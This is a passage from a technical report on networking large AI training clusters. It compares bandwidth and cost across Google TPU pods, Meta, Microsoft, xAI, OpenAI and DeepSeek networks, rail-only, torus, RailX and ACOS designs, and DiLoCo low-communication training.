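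This only works if an island can hold at least one whole copy of the model. Otherwise pipeline, expert or tensor traffic also has to cross the low-bandwidth links. *UBEP* (2026), a paper on expert parallelism, notes that many operators confine tensor and expert parallelism to a single server because the network between ordinary servers is too slow. Short training steps are also a problem because sending the gradients takes the same time however little computation each step involves.

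### Runs across pods, buildings and regions

Google has relied on low-bandwidth links between groups of chips for longer than any other operator with a published record. Each of its TPUs has a built-in router and connects directly to its neighbours, and optical switches join the racks. A group connected this way, called a pod, has 4,096 chips for the TPU v4 and 8,960 for the TPU v5p, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026). Google connects separate pods through its ordinary data-centre network.

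Google trained its language model PaLM on 6,144 TPU v4 chips in two pods for 56 days, according to a talk by Jouppi and Swing (2023). It then trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, across several data centres. Each copy of the model stayed within a pod, and the pods exchanged gradients. *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on the model, states that the existing network was fast enough to do this at every step. Google divided the training of Gemini 2.5 the same way, across several pods of 8,960 TPU v5p chips in several data centres, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025). The method also works with small pods. *Gemma* (2024) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model on 16 pods of 256 chips that combined their gradients over the data-centre network.

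None of these reports gives the bandwidth between pods, but Google Cloud lists 50 Gbps per TPU v5p for the data-centre network that connects pods. Inside a pod, each chip has 4,800 Gbps in each direction, 96 times as much. Google may have given its own training runs more bandwidth between pods, but those chips probably sit in similar servers.

Google has also tested a much larger cluster made of smaller pods. In a job described by Google Cloud, each pod of 256 TPU v5e chips held its own copy of a model with up to 128 billion parameters. According to Google figures reposted by AIPressRoom, the job used 199 pods, or nearly 51,000 chips, with a total bandwidth of 1,270 terabits per second between pods and 73,400 within them. That is about 25 Gbps per chip between pods, a 58th of the bandwidth within them. At first, copying data between the chips and their host servers caused delays that grew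 with the number of pods, until Google changed the software. An owner joining islands through their host servers would probably need to make similar changes.

GPU clusters usually have lower-bandwidth front-end networks than Google's. Patel and Nishball give the example of an upgrade from 100 to 200 Gbps per server, or from 12.5 to 25 Gbps for each of its eight H100s. Since an H100 is about twice as fast as a TPU v5p, it has between an eighth and a quarter of the TPU's bandwidth between islands for the same amount of computing. In the example above, the exchange between islands would take 2 to 4.5 seconds. That would be tolerable in a 20-second step, especially if the accelerators could compute during the exchange, but it would slow a 5-second step considerably.

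The unnamed firm joined its InfiniBand islands by front-end Ethernet to save money. Patel and Nishball warn that mixture-of-experts models, with their larger gradients, might force the front-end network to grow until it costs as much as the back-end network. A burst of data loading from storage can also delay the gradients, which makes every accelerator wait. *TPU Rack Overview* (Makhija, 2025) describes the same conflict in Google's newer systems, where traffic between pods and data from storage share the same network cards.

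Microsoft has gone further and linked AI sites in different regions. Scott Guthrie, who runs its cloud business, said in 2025 that a dedicated wide-area network with up to 400 terabits per second would allow training across several regions. Microsoft later announced that the network connected its new sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta. In the example, each of two sites would send 7.2 terabytes of gradients per step, which takes about 0.15 seconds at 400 terabits per second. That capacity is ample for data parallelism, although Microsoft has not published the speed of a run that used it. OpenAI has said that it trained GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster, but it has not given the bandwidth between them.

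Meta is building a similar network for Prometheus, a one-gigawatt cluster in several buildings. Meta (2026) reports a typical oversubscription of 4.5:1 into the layer of switches that joins the buildings, and between 16 and 48 petabits per second between each pair of regions. Even 16 petabits per second would fill 20,000 ports at 800 Gbps. Exchanging gradients takes far less bandwidth than that, so an owner of surplus accelerators wouldn't need to match it. Meta presumably wants the extra capacity to run many jobs across regions or to carry other training traffic.

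Long links can require switches with more memory. Meta's training network avoids losing packets partly by having a switch signal the sender to pause as its memory fills up. Data keeps arriving until the pause takes effect, and the switch must have room for it. Over 100 kilometres of fibre, the round trip takes about a millisecond, during which an 800 Gbps link delivers 100 megabytes. Ordinary switch chips have far less memory than that per port, so Meta uses switches with deep buffers for the long links. An owner with only ordinary switches would need software that can handle lost packets, and would probably get less throughput from each link.

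Newer protocols are easing this limit. In August 2026, Meta (2026) published the specification of MetaRoCE, a protocol designed to run AI traffic over ordinary Ethernet equipment, and said it had built clusters of hundreds of thousands of GPUs across several data centres and regions. Meta did not say how many of those GPUs had worked on a single training run.

### Clusters with one fast network

Other operators have put around 100,000 accelerators on one network. In 2024, xAI, now SpaceXAI, built its first Colossus cluster in Memphis with 100,000 H100-generation Nvidia GPUs, connected by three tiers of Nvidia Ethernet switches with 128 ports at 400 Gbps. Lightwave's *NVIDIA's 800G Ethernet switch powers the AI-based Colossal supercomputer* (2024) reports that the companies built the site and the cluster in 122 days, and that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived.

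Colossus shows that a very large cluster can be connected quickly if the parts arrive on time. Reusing old equipment would probably take longer than Colossus's 122 days, because the owner would first have to dismantle, test and sort it. Colossus's network performance is less certain. Nvidia claims 95 per cent "data throughput" with no packets lost to collisions, but it was advertising its own switches, and a network can run near its rated speed while GPUs wait for other reasons. Neither Nvidia nor xAI has published the oversubscription ratio.

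The best-documented frontier clusters of 2026 belong to OpenAI and Microsoft. Araujo and colleagues call them only Cluster A and Cluster B. Both contain Nvidia GB200 systems with an 800 Gbps network card for each GPU. Cluster A splits each card's bandwidth over four network planes and Cluster B over eight, and both need only two tiers of switches. OpenAI ran a training job with 50,000 GPUs on Cluster A, and the paper also describes a job with 75,000. In a test on Cluster B, 42,000 GPUs each exchanged data with a neighbour at up to 92 gigabytes per second, out of a possible 100. The paper mentions that an extended version of the routing scheme forwards traffic between clusters, but doesn't give the amount of traffic.

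According to StorageReview, Google's 2026 network, Virgo, connects more than 134,000 of its newest training chips without blocking, at a total of 47 petabits per second. That is about 350 Gbps per chip, seven times what Google Cloud lists for the TPU v5p.

| Cluster or run | Accelerators | Island | Per accelerator, inside the island | Per accelerator, between islands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 405B | 16,384 H100s | 3,072 | 400 Gbps | 57 Gbps (7:1) |
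| Meta, test across four buildings | 98,304 H100s | Not given | 400 Gbps | 143 Gbps (2.8:1) |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Several pods of TPU v5p | 8,960 | 4,800 Gbps | 50 Gbps, if as in Google's cloud |
| Google, cloud test | About 51,000 TPU v5e | 256 | 1,440 Gbps | 25 Gbps |
| xAI, first Colossus | 100,000 Hopper GPUs | Not published | 400 Gbps | Not published |
| OpenAI, Cluster A | 50,000 GB200 GPUs in one job | Whole cluster, by design | 800 Gbps | No separate islands |

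Bandwidths between islands assume that all accelerators send at once.

The newest clusters have more bandwidth between distant accelerators than those of 2024, but this does not necessarily mean that limited bandwidth had held training back. Optical links and switches are a small part of a cluster's price, so an operator with a free choice would buy extra bandwidth even for a modest gain. Fast links also save engineers from planning where each part of a job runs, which is the reason Araujo and colleagues give for wanting full bandwidth.

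### Throughput lost to thin links

No operator in this record has published the speed of the same training run on both a thin network and a full one. Meta's Llama 3 report comes closest. Useful training used 43 per cent of the GPUs' theoretical speed on 8,192 GPUs and 41 per cent on 16,384, a drop the report attributes to the smaller batch of data that each copy of the model processed. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the 7:1 links, because 8,192 GPUs already fill more than two islands, so both runs used those links.

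Salpekar and colleagues measured about 450 trillion operations per second per GPU on 98,304 GPUs, compared with 400 trillion for Llama 3 on 16,384. This suggests that the network between buildings did not badly limit training, although the models were different and the larger run may have used less precise arithmetic, which is faster. The paper's only comparison is between training with and without its method for handling failures, and the speed was the same. It also reports 40 to 45 gigabytes per second for an all-reduce between islands, close to the 50 that the network card allows, but each test used at most 16 GPUs, far too few to fill the links between islands.

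*RAPID-LLM* (2025) gives some idea of what happens when the bandwidth shortage reaches further down the network. It simulates training a 405-billion-parameter Llama model on up to 4,096 GPUs, with either 400 or 200 gigabytes per second for each server. Halving the bandwidth made no difference up to 2,048 GPUs, but at 4,096 the best arrangement ran 1.64 times slower. The total batch was the same at every size, so each GPU had less computing to do between exchanges as the cluster grew. This result matters most for the 2.2:1 design, which connects all 65,536 accelerators by cutting bandwidth at the first tier, whereas an owner who keeps whole islands retains that bandwidth.

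The operators also had advantages that an owner of surplus accelerators would lack. Meta, Google and OpenAI each designed their networks, software and training runs together, with new parts of matching speeds. Meta wrote its own communication library, which cut the time per training step of its Llama 4 models by up to 12 per cent, according to Si and colleagues. Islands bought in different years would have to wait for the slowest one in each step.

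### DeepSeek's network

The Chinese company DeepSeek had to use restricted parts, so it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, the version of the H100 with slower NVLink. V3, released in December 2024, is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, so training it creates heavy traffic between servers. DeepSeek limited each token to experts in at most four servers. It also reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each GPU for managing communication, giving up some computing power to make better use of the network.

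DeepSeek built its back-end network from eight separate planes. The first GPU of every server connects to the first plane, the second GPU to the second plane, and so on. Each plane is an ordinary two-tier network of 64-port switches that can serve 2,048 GPUs, so eight planes can serve 16,384. Data for a GPU on another plane must pass through another GPU in the same server, which adds some delay. Rail-only networks are closely related and also omit the switches between planes.

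DeepSeek's engineers compared the cost with that of ordinary fat trees:

| Network of 64-port switches | Largest size | Switches | Estimated cost | Cost per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tiers, one plane | 2,048 | 96 | $9 million | $4,390 |
| Two tiers, eight planes | 16,384 | 768 | $72 million | $4,390 |
| Three tiers, one plane | 65,536 | 5,120 | $491 million | $7,500 |

The eight-plane network costs about 40 per cent less per GPU than a three-tier network. DeepSeek found that V3 trained at practically the same speed on it as on a single-plane network. But the test used only about 2,000 GPUs, because policy and regulatory constraints had kept the company from deploying more. Nobody has publicly shown that the design works as well at its full size.

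Based on the table, rewiring the 32 islands in groups of eight also seems a better way to join them. Eight islands of 2,048 accelerators have 768 switches in total, exactly as many as one eight-plane network of 16,384 accelerators needs. Rewiring each group into such a network would connect the 65,536 accelerators as four islands, with no new switches or links.

These larger islands would need much less bandwidth between them, since eight times as many accelerators would share the same gradients. Oversubscription of 56:1 between the four islands would slow the exchange no more than 7:1 does between the 32 smaller ones. Based on the port counts for joining whole islands, the owner would have to leave out about 1 per cent of the accelerators, compared with 9 per cent at 7:1.

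This layout needs a hall with about 25 megawatts of IT power for each group of 16,384 GPUs, and cables long enough to reach across it. The servers need fast internal links, because traffic between planes passes through those links. H100 servers have more than twice the NVLink bandwidth of the H800 servers that DeepSeek used, so they should handle this traffic at least as well.

### Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

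Export controls left Huawei with weaker chips, but it could buy as many optical modules as it wanted from Chinese factories. An owner of surplus accelerators has the opposite problem. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system, introduced in 2025, joins 384 Ascend 910C accelerators into a single scale-up network across 16 racks. Each chip is about a third as fast as the GPUs in Nvidia's 72-GPU rack. The whole system is about 1.7 times as fast as the rack on paper, but it draws roughly four times the power.

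Huawei's system contains 6,912 optical modules of 400 Gbps, or 18 per accelerator. Cisco's design for Nvidia racks uses four 800 Gbps modules per GPU for the back-end network. Huawei needs so many because its fastest network runs between racks over fibre, while Nvidia's runs within a single rack over copper.

An owner with plenty of accelerators and few optical modules would make the opposite trade-off and keep heavy traffic on copper inside servers and racks. The 7:1 design for the 32 islands needs 8,584 optical links between islands, or about 17,200 module ends at 400 Gbps. Three CloudMatrix systems use more modules than that to connect only 1,152 accelerators.

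## Tests of networks that use fewer parts

DeepSeek used fewer switches by giving each GPU position in a server its own network. Researchers have proposed several other ways to leave out switches or transceivers, and they claim to cut the network's cost by anywhere from about a fifth to more than nine tenths. Most of the evidence comes from calculation and simulation, although rail-only networks and the torus in Google's TPU pods have trained real models. The newer optical designs have run only in simulators.

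### Rail-only networks

A rail is the set of accelerators that hold the same position in every server. A cluster of eight-GPU servers has eight rails, and the first contains GPU 1 of every server. In the rail-optimised wiring that Nvidia recommends, each rail has its own leaf switches, and spine switches join the rails. *Rail-only* (Wang, Ghobadi and colleagues, 2023) examined how much traffic needs those spine switches.

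One study calculated the traffic from training language models of 146 billion to 1 trillion parameters on up to 3,072 A100s, the Nvidia generation before the H100. It found that more than 99 per cent of GPU pairs exchange nothing. Over three quarters of the data comes from tensor parallelism and stays inside the servers. For the largest model, the GPUs in a server exchange about 300 gigabytes, compared with about 6 gigabytes between servers.

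Traffic between servers also stays within a rail, because the developer decides which GPU does which part of the work. If GPU 3 in every server holds the third slice of that server's layers, it sums gradients only with the GPU 3s that hold the same slice in other copies of the model. Pipeline stages can likewise pass results to the GPU in the same position in the next server.

Wang and colleagues therefore remove the switches that join the rails and use the freed ports for more GPUs. Each rail becomes a separate, smaller fat tree. As in DeepSeek's network, a message for a GPU on another rail first crosses NVLink to the GPU on that rail in the sender's server. Nvidia's communication library already supports this detour, for clusters with oversubscribed spines.

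The detour takes extra time when every GPU sends data to every other. If there are y servers of x GPUs and each pair of GPUs exchanges an amount D, each GPU sends x(y − 1)D through its network card, and forwarding adds y(x − 1)D over the server's internal links. These amounts are nearly equal, so forwarding lengthens the operation by roughly the ratio of the card's speed to the internal speed. That ratio is 400/3,600, or 11 per cent, for an H100 server, and 25 per cent for an H800 server, whose internal links are slower. In the mixture-of-experts model that Wang and colleagues studied, this kind of traffic made up 27 per cent of the total, so with H100s the detour would lengthen communication by about 3 per cent.

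The claimed savings are 38 to 77 per cent of the network's cost and 37 to 75 per cent of its power. These figures depend heavily on how many GPUs NVLink joins. The published switch counts match NVLink groups of 256 GPUs, as in Nvidia's DGX GH200 system. With groups of that size, each rail of a 65,536-GPU cluster contains 256 GPUs. NVLink joins only eight GPUs in an H100 server, so each rail of the same-sized cluster contains 8,192 GPUs, and a network of 64-port switches needs a third tier to connect them.

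| Ports per switch | Switches in a full fat tree | Rail-only, 256 GPUs per NVLink group | Rail-only, 8 GPUs per server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 5,120 | 3,072 | 5,120 |
| 128 | 2,560 | 1,536 | 1,536 |
| 256 | 1,280 | 256 | 768 |

All rows are for 65,536 GPUs. The last column applies the fat-tree formulas to eight rails of 8,192.

An owner of H100 servers and 64-port switches would therefore save nothing at this size, because two tiers of those switches can connect at most 16,384 GPUs, as in DeepSeek's network. A larger cluster would require buying the same third tier as before. Two tiers of newer equipment could connect more GPUs. With 128-port switches, an owner could merge eight full islands of 8,192 GPUs into one rail-only network of 65,536, using the switches they already have. Racks of 72 GPUs have 72 rails, so two tiers of 64-port switches could connect 147,456 GPUs.

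A rail-only network needs optics but no special switch or card. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) lists the extra transceivers as the main drawback of rail wiring. If the old islands use copper between GPUs and leaf switches, the owner has optics for only half the links in a two-tier rail-only network.

The network is less flexible when a GPU fails, because an idle GPU on another rail cannot simply take its place. The operator has to move the whole server's work.

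### A training run on a rails-only cluster

The AI company Zyphra has built a network of this kind with IBM and AMD. According to Zyphra, the cluster has 1,024 AMD MI300X accelerators, eight in each of 128 servers, and every accelerator has its own 400 Gbps network card. The rails have separate two-tier networks.

*Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (Anthony, Tokpanov and colleagues, 2025) describes using this network to train ZAYA1 on about 14 trillion tokens. ZAYA1 is a mixture-of-experts model with 8.3 billion parameters and uses about 760 million of them for each token. It matched strong open models with several times as many active parameters, so the network was good enough for a serious training run.

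This test was easy on the network, though. Each MI300X has 192 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the whole model with all 16 of its experts. The servers only had to sum gradients with each other, and no token crossed the network to reach an expert. Rail-only networks handle sums best, because a staged all-reduce needs no traffic between rails outside the server. Anthony and colleagues found that a server's eight network cards could easily handle the sums while the GPUs computed, unless the model was extremely small. They expect runs that do send traffic between rails to be slightly slower than on a full fat tree.

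That loss could be larger on AMD servers than on Nvidia ones. An H100 server has internal switches that give any two GPUs the full NVLink speed. In Zyphra's MI300X servers, each pair of GPUs has a direct link of 64 gigabytes (512 gigabits) per second, and the GPUs reach full speed only when all eight exchange data at once. Forwarding a large message to one neighbour is therefore not much faster than sending it over the 400 Gbps network. Owners of surplus MI300X servers have more reason than H100 owners to be careful about traffic between rails.

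### Why mixture-of-experts models are harder to connect

Unlike a staged all-reduce, expert parallelism cannot shrink its traffic along the way. Each token's data is different and must reach a particular expert, so the network has to carry all of it.

Accelerators also send tokens far more often than gradients. In each layer with experts, tokens travel out and back once when the model computes its output and again when it computes gradients. A model with 60 such layers therefore makes 240 one-way transfers per batch. The accelerators can send gradients in the background, but they usually have to wait for tokens before computing the next layer.

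Little of this traffic stays within eight-GPU servers. Wang and colleagues analysed an example with 128 experts on 128 GPUs in 16 servers. Each GPU exchanges data with 127 others, only seven of them in its own server, so about 94 per cent of the expert traffic crosses the network if tokens spread evenly. Developers can reduce the network traffic by restricting where tokens go. DeepSeek, for example, limited each token to experts in four servers.

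Networks that make data pass through intermediate accelerators lose the most performance. A message that takes three hops uses bandwidth on three links, which leaves less for other traffic. Network engineers call this the bandwidth tax.

### Wiring accelerators directly to each other

The cheapest network has no packet switches. In a torus, each accelerator connects directly to its neighbours in a grid, and the links at the edges wrap around to the opposite side. Google's TPU pods use a three-dimensional torus, with six links per chip.

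Feng and colleagues estimate that a torus for 4,096 chips costs $45 million, assuming 1.8 terabytes per second per chip. A two-tier fat tree with the same bandwidth costs $416 million and serves only 2,048 chips. Adding optical switches like Google's, which let the operator change the shape of the torus and avoid failed parts, raises the cost of the torus to $186 million.

For summing gradients, the plain torus costs about 5 per cent as much as the fat tree for each unit of bandwidth. For all-to-all traffic, however, it costs 1.46 times as much as the fat tree per unit of bandwidth, because it can carry only 4.2 per cent as much data across the whole network as its chips can send. A torus with Google's optical switches costs 5.5 times as much as the fat tree for this traffic.

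An owner of TPU pods already has a torus. A single H100 has only one network card, so it cannot have six neighbours, but an H100 server has eight cards. In principle, an owner with no switches could wire each server to four others in a two-dimensional grid, using two cards for each neighbour. Pipeline traffic would run along one direction of the grid and gradients along the other. For 65,536 accelerators, this takes 32,768 fibres. Each kind of traffic would get at most half of the server's bandwidth, which might be enough for a dense model (one without experts).

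This design rests on arithmetic and has not been tested. A failed server would cut a row and a column of the grid, and someone would have to write software that routes data through the servers. An owner who has lost all access to switches would still be better off with this grid than with unconnected servers.

### RailX

An optical circuit switch connects one fibre to another by steering the light, without reading the data. It has no fast switch chip and needs no transceivers of its own, but each input reaches only one output until the operator resets the switch.

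RailX, the design by Feng and colleagues, combines these switches with nodes, each a square of accelerators joined by very short, fast links. Optical ports along the edges of the square connect it to the circuit switches, which join the nodes into rings. Each rail forms a ring that visits the nodes in a different order. With five nodes and four rails, every node is next to every other node on two of the rings. The rings suit all-reduce, and the direct connections between nodes give all-to-all traffic a short path.

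With 128-port circuit switches and 25 chips per node, a single layer of switches can connect 102,400 chips. Feng and colleagues estimate that networking about 200,000 chips would cost $1.3 billion with RailX, compared with $84 billion for a similar-sized non-blocking fat tree. Both figures assume 1.8 terabytes per second per chip, 36 times the speed of an H100's network card, and exclude the links inside the nodes. The fat tree has about 14 times the bandwidth for all-to-all traffic, but RailX still costs less than half as much per unit of all-to-all bandwidth and less than a tenth as much per unit of all-reduce bandwidth.

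The simulations behind these claims are much smaller. In a simulation of 1,296 chips, RailX reached 80 per cent of its theoretical all-to-all speed, provided that the links inside each node had at least twice the bandwidth of those outside. The simulated traffic came from an analytical model, which the designers checked against small training runs on real hardware.

Building RailX as designed would take new nodes and new optical switches. An H100 server could serve as a node, since NVLink provides the fast internal connections, but it has too few ports. Its eight network cards make four rails, which can directly link five servers, or nine in a three-by-three grid, for a maximum of 72 GPUs. Larger groups would have to use a torus.

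RailX normally sets its circuit switches once, at the start of a training job, so technicians could make the same connections by hand at a patch panel, a passive board where fibres plug into each other. They would have to rewire the panel whenever a server failed or the owner wanted a different layout.

### ACOS

*ACOS* (Amir, Krebs and colleagues, 2026) replaces the large circuit switch with many tiny ones, each of which can connect a fibre to one of two to four others. Because the different kinds of parallelism mostly take turns, the network can change shape during a training step. Small switches at each GPU connect it to a ring for tensor parallelism, then to a line of pipeline stages or a larger ring for gradients. For expert traffic, the switches select a random network in which any GPU can reach any other in a few hops.

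Each change takes 8 milliseconds with the switches the designers priced. The GPUs control the switches without a central computer, because all the GPUs run the same sequence of operations. A GPU detects that its neighbour has switched when light arrives on the link.

ACOS uses much less fast electronics than a three-tier fat tree because it needs only one optical end per GPU, at the network card, instead of six. But it adds many optical switches, most of which cost $22 to $70 each. The version that can recover from failures of both servers and racks has about 66 per GPU, or 4.3 million for 65,536 GPUs. Amir and colleagues estimate that ACOS costs 27 per cent less overall than a packet-switched network at 4,096 GPUs and 19 per cent less at 32,768. Small clusters that can do without most of the flexibility could save up to 70 per cent.

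Simulations tested the speed of ACOS with 64 and 1,024 GPUs, at 800 Gbps per GPU. On 64 GPUs, two dense Llama 3 models trained as fast as on a non-blocking packet-switched network. Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model whose expert groups contain eight GPUs, was 4 to 5 per cent slower. Qwen-2, with groups of 16, was up to 43 per cent slower. A fixed three-dimensional torus was slower than ACOS throughout, because it permanently divides each GPU's bandwidth among three directions and each operation uses only one of them.

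An owner could not assemble ACOS from old H100 clusters. ACOS needs network cards that can split an 800 Gbps port into eight 100 Gbps ports, as recent Nvidia and Broadcom cards can. The light also weakens at every switch, so ACOS uses modules rated for 2 kilometres even for short links, and the multimode modules in most small islands would not work. The optical switches are ordinary telecommunications products and probably need no advanced chips, so they might stay on sale after the loss of Taiwan's foundries, though no maker is likely to have millions in stock.

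Amir and colleagues describe their evaluation as theoretical. The communication software would need changes, and they did not test whether current transceivers can detect a new connection quickly enough.

### How much speed a training run loses

The available figures on thinner networks come from models and simulations, and they disagree mainly because they assume different amounts of computing between exchanges.

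| Training run | Change in the network | Increase in step time |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, 1 trillion parameters, 8-GPU servers (Wang and colleagues) | 400 to 100 Gbps per GPU | 56% |
| Dense, 1 trillion parameters, 256-GPU groups (Wang and colleagues) | 400 to 100 Gbps per GPU | 9% |
| Mixtral, 64 GPUs (Amir and colleagues) | Packet switches replaced by ACOS | 4–5% |
| Qwen-2, 64 GPUs (Amir and colleagues) | Packet switches replaced by ACOS | 43% at worst |

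Wang and colleagues report the first two results in the opposite direction, as improvements of 35.9 and 8.0 per cent when bandwidth rises from 100 to 400 Gbps. In the table, these count as reductions in step time.

Their model predicted the training efficiency of real clusters of up to 280 A100 servers with an error of 1.8 per cent for a trillion-parameter model and 10.8 per cent for one with 22 billion parameters. However, it assumes that the work is divided in the best way and that the hardware is fairly ideal.

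A larger batch reduces the share of time lost to a slow network because the GPUs compute for longer between exchanges. For a trillion-parameter model on 32,768 GPUs in eight-GPU servers, Wang and colleagues estimate that training with a batch of 256 sequences reaches 65 per cent of the speed it would have with NVLink between all the GPUs. With 4,096 sequences, it reaches 85 per cent. An owner with slow links could therefore recover some speed by using larger batches, although a model eventually learns less per example when batches become very large.

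In a simulation of Qwen-2, a mixture-of-experts model, one training step takes 171.89 seconds when every pair of GPUs in each expert group has a direct link, about the same as with packet switches. With ACOS, each GPU has eight links for its 15 partners, and the step takes 205.39 seconds, which is 33.5 seconds (19 per cent) longer.

Eight of the 15 partners are one hop away and the other seven are probably two, so the average message uses 22/15, or about 1.47, links. If the links share the load evenly, expert traffic takes 47 per cent longer than it would with direct connections. The 33.5-second increase therefore suggests that expert traffic takes about 72 seconds of the 172-second step. Halving the bandwidth would add about 72 seconds, or 42 per cent, to the step, not counting the slowdown in other traffic. Uneven use of the experts adds much less time. When Amir and colleagues replaced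 even traffic with a pattern recorded from a real training run, the step took 3.65 seconds longer.

ACOS uses one 800 Gbps network for all traffic, while H100 servers use NVLink internally and 400 Gbps cards to reach other servers. If a group of 16 GPUs spans two H100 servers, eight of each GPU's 15 partners are in the other server. The cards would carry just over half of the expert traffic at half the speed of ACOS's network. That would take about 77 seconds, close to the simulated figure.

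Wang and colleagues' estimates for dense models can be used to compare the three ways of joining 32 islands of 2,048 accelerators with old switches. If a training step consists of computing time plus communication time, and communication time is inversely proportional to bandwidth, their figures imply that communication takes about 19 per cent of the step at 400 Gbps. The design with a 2.2:1 first tier connects all 65,536 accelerators but leaves each one about 180 Gbps outside its leaf switch. Communication would take 2.2 times as long and the whole step would take 23 per cent longer, so the cluster would do the work of about 53,000 accelerators on a full network.

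Keeping islands whole connects only 59,392 accelerators, but exchanging gradients over the slow links takes just under a second for a model with 1.8 trillion parameters. In a 20-second step, if sending and computing don't overlap, the cluster would do the work of about 56,600 accelerators. The non-blocking design ranks last, with 39,300 accelerators.

The gap between the first two is small enough that the layout of the job could reverse it. The 23 per cent loss assumes that all traffic between servers slows down. If a developer used rail-optimised wiring and fitted each copy of the model into a group of 44 servers, only the gradient traffic would slow down. A mixture-of-experts model needs this placement far more than a dense model does, because any expert traffic that left the group would cross the low-bandwidth links hundreds of times in every step.

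## Experiments in training with little communication

All the designs so far have the islands exchange gradients at every training step. In low-communication training, each group of accelerators instead trains its own copy of the model for many steps before exchanging results with the other groups. An owner who could train a frontier model this way would need only modest links between sites instead of one fast network.

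### DiLoCo step by step

The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in 2023. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, describe how it works. Each round has four stages:

1. All groups start from the same parameters. Each takes H training steps on its own share of the data, using an ordinary "inner" optimiser such as AdamW.
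2. Each group subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference, known as the outer gradient, sums up all H steps in one set of numbers the size of the model.
3. The groups average their outer gradients with an all-reduce.
4. Each group applies the average to the starting parameters, using a second "outer" optimiser. All groups now have the same parameters again and begin the next round.

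If M groups start from parameters θ and end the round at θ₁ to θ_M, the average outer gradient is Δ = (1/M) Σ(θ − θₘ). Subtracting Δ from θ would give the average of the groups' parameters. DiLoCo's outer optimiser also uses Nesterov momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds, so the parameters move further in directions that stay consistent from round to round. In the 2023 experiments, this produced much better models than plain averaging.

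DiLoCo is not mathematically equivalent to ordinary training, because the groups' copies of the model drift apart during a round. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the original experiments ran up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality.

### Bandwidth for a 1.8-trillion-parameter model

In the earlier example of 32 islands and a 1.8-trillion-parameter model, each island sends about 14 terabytes per exchange, at four bytes per parameter. Ordinary data parallelism needs an exchange at every step. For the exchange to lengthen a 20-second step by only 5 per cent, it has to finish in one second, which requires 112 Tbps per island.

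With DiLoCo and H = 24, the islands exchange the same amount of data once every 480 seconds. Pausing for 24 seconds each time slows training by the same 5 per cent, so each island needs 4.7 Tbps. But the links between islands sit idle for the other 456 seconds.

Streaming DiLoCo, published in 2025, removes these bursts. It divides the parameters into fragments and synchronises them in turn. With 24 fragments and H = 24, the islands exchange one fragment at every step, and each parameter is still exchanged only once every 24 steps. The islands keep training while a fragment travels and apply the result a few steps later. The exchange can therefore use the whole 20 seconds, which reduces the required bandwidth to 232 Gbps.

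| Method | Each island sends | Time allowed | Bandwidth per island |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 14 TB every step | 1 second | 112 Tbps |
| DiLoCo, H = 24 | 14 TB every 24 steps | 24 seconds | 4.7 Tbps |
| Streaming DiLoCo, 32 bits per parameter | 0.58 TB every step | 20 seconds | 232 Gbps |
| Streaming DiLoCo, 16 bits | 0.29 TB every step | 20 seconds | 116 Gbps |
| Streaming DiLoCo, 4 bits | 0.07 TB every step | 20 seconds | 29 Gbps |

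The table somewhat overstates Streaming DiLoCo's advantage, because ordinary training can also overlap part of its communication with computation. If ordinary training could spread its exchange over the whole step, it would need 5.6 Tbps per island, 24 times what Streaming DiLoCo needs at the same precision.

Even so, a single 400 Gbps port per island could carry Streaming DiLoCo's traffic. The 7:1 design for joining whole islands gives each island 296 such links.

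Lowering precision to about 4 bits reduces communication with little harm to the model, but going lower makes the model much worse. When Douillard and colleagues compressed the outer gradients of a 2-billion-parameter model from 16 bits to 4, its loss (prediction error) on held-out data rose by only 0.09 per cent. At 2 bits it rose by 32 per cent, and at 1 bit by 83 per cent.

Fragments also have to be of similar size, because the largest one sets the peak bandwidth. Streaming DiLoCo originally built fragments from whole layers, so when a model had fewer layers than there were steps in a round, some steps had nothing to send and others had a lot. The newer version sorts the model's tensors (its blocks of parameters) by size and puts each into whichever fragment is smallest so far. The largest fragment is then guaranteed to be at most a third bigger than it would be under the best possible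 division. The change barely affected model quality.

### Learners that never wait

Streaming DiLoCo still synchronizes the groups, so one slow or broken group delays all of them. Decoupled DiLoCo, described in the 2026 paper, removes this dependence between groups.

Each group, called a learner, trains continuously without waiting for the others. A separate program, the syncer, keeps the official copy of the parameters and runs the outer optimiser. It does little arithmetic and can run on ordinary processors (CPUs), which communicate with the learners over the data-centre network. An owner would need no extra accelerators or back-end equipment for it.

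When a fragment's turn comes, the syncer waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, have reported their progress. The quorum was one learner in most of the experiments. The syncer then allows up to one more training step for others to report, which Douillard and colleagues call a grace window. It collects the fragment from every learner that reported in time, combines the copies and sends back the updated fragment. The combination gives more weight to learners that have processed more tokens since the last update, and none to failed learners. A learner that returns after a long failure copies its parameters and optimiser state from a healthy one.

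The syncer also needs a different way of averaging when there are many learners, because their outer gradients point in nearly unrelated directions. A plain average of M gradients is only about 1/√M as long as each one. Douillard and colleagues average the lengths and the directions separately, which keeps the update at its normal size. With 16 learners, this raised a small model's average score on vision benchmarks from 28.2 to 33.6.

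### Model quality in Google DeepMind's tests

The tests used versions of Google's Gemma 4 models and compared training on eight learners with ordinary data parallelism. The scores come from runs without simulated failures and are averages over seven text benchmarks and seven vision benchmarks.

| Model | Training tokens | Text: ordinary / decoupled | Vision: ordinary / decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|
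| Dense, 2 billion parameters | 26 billion | 55.1 / 54.4 | 38.2 / 37.6 |
| Dense, 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 / 62.8 | 49.3 / 47.2 |
| Dense, 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 / 68.0 | 56.2 / 55.3 |
| Mixture of experts, 2.8 billion active | 170 billion | 68.4 / 67.9 | 54.9 / 55.1 |

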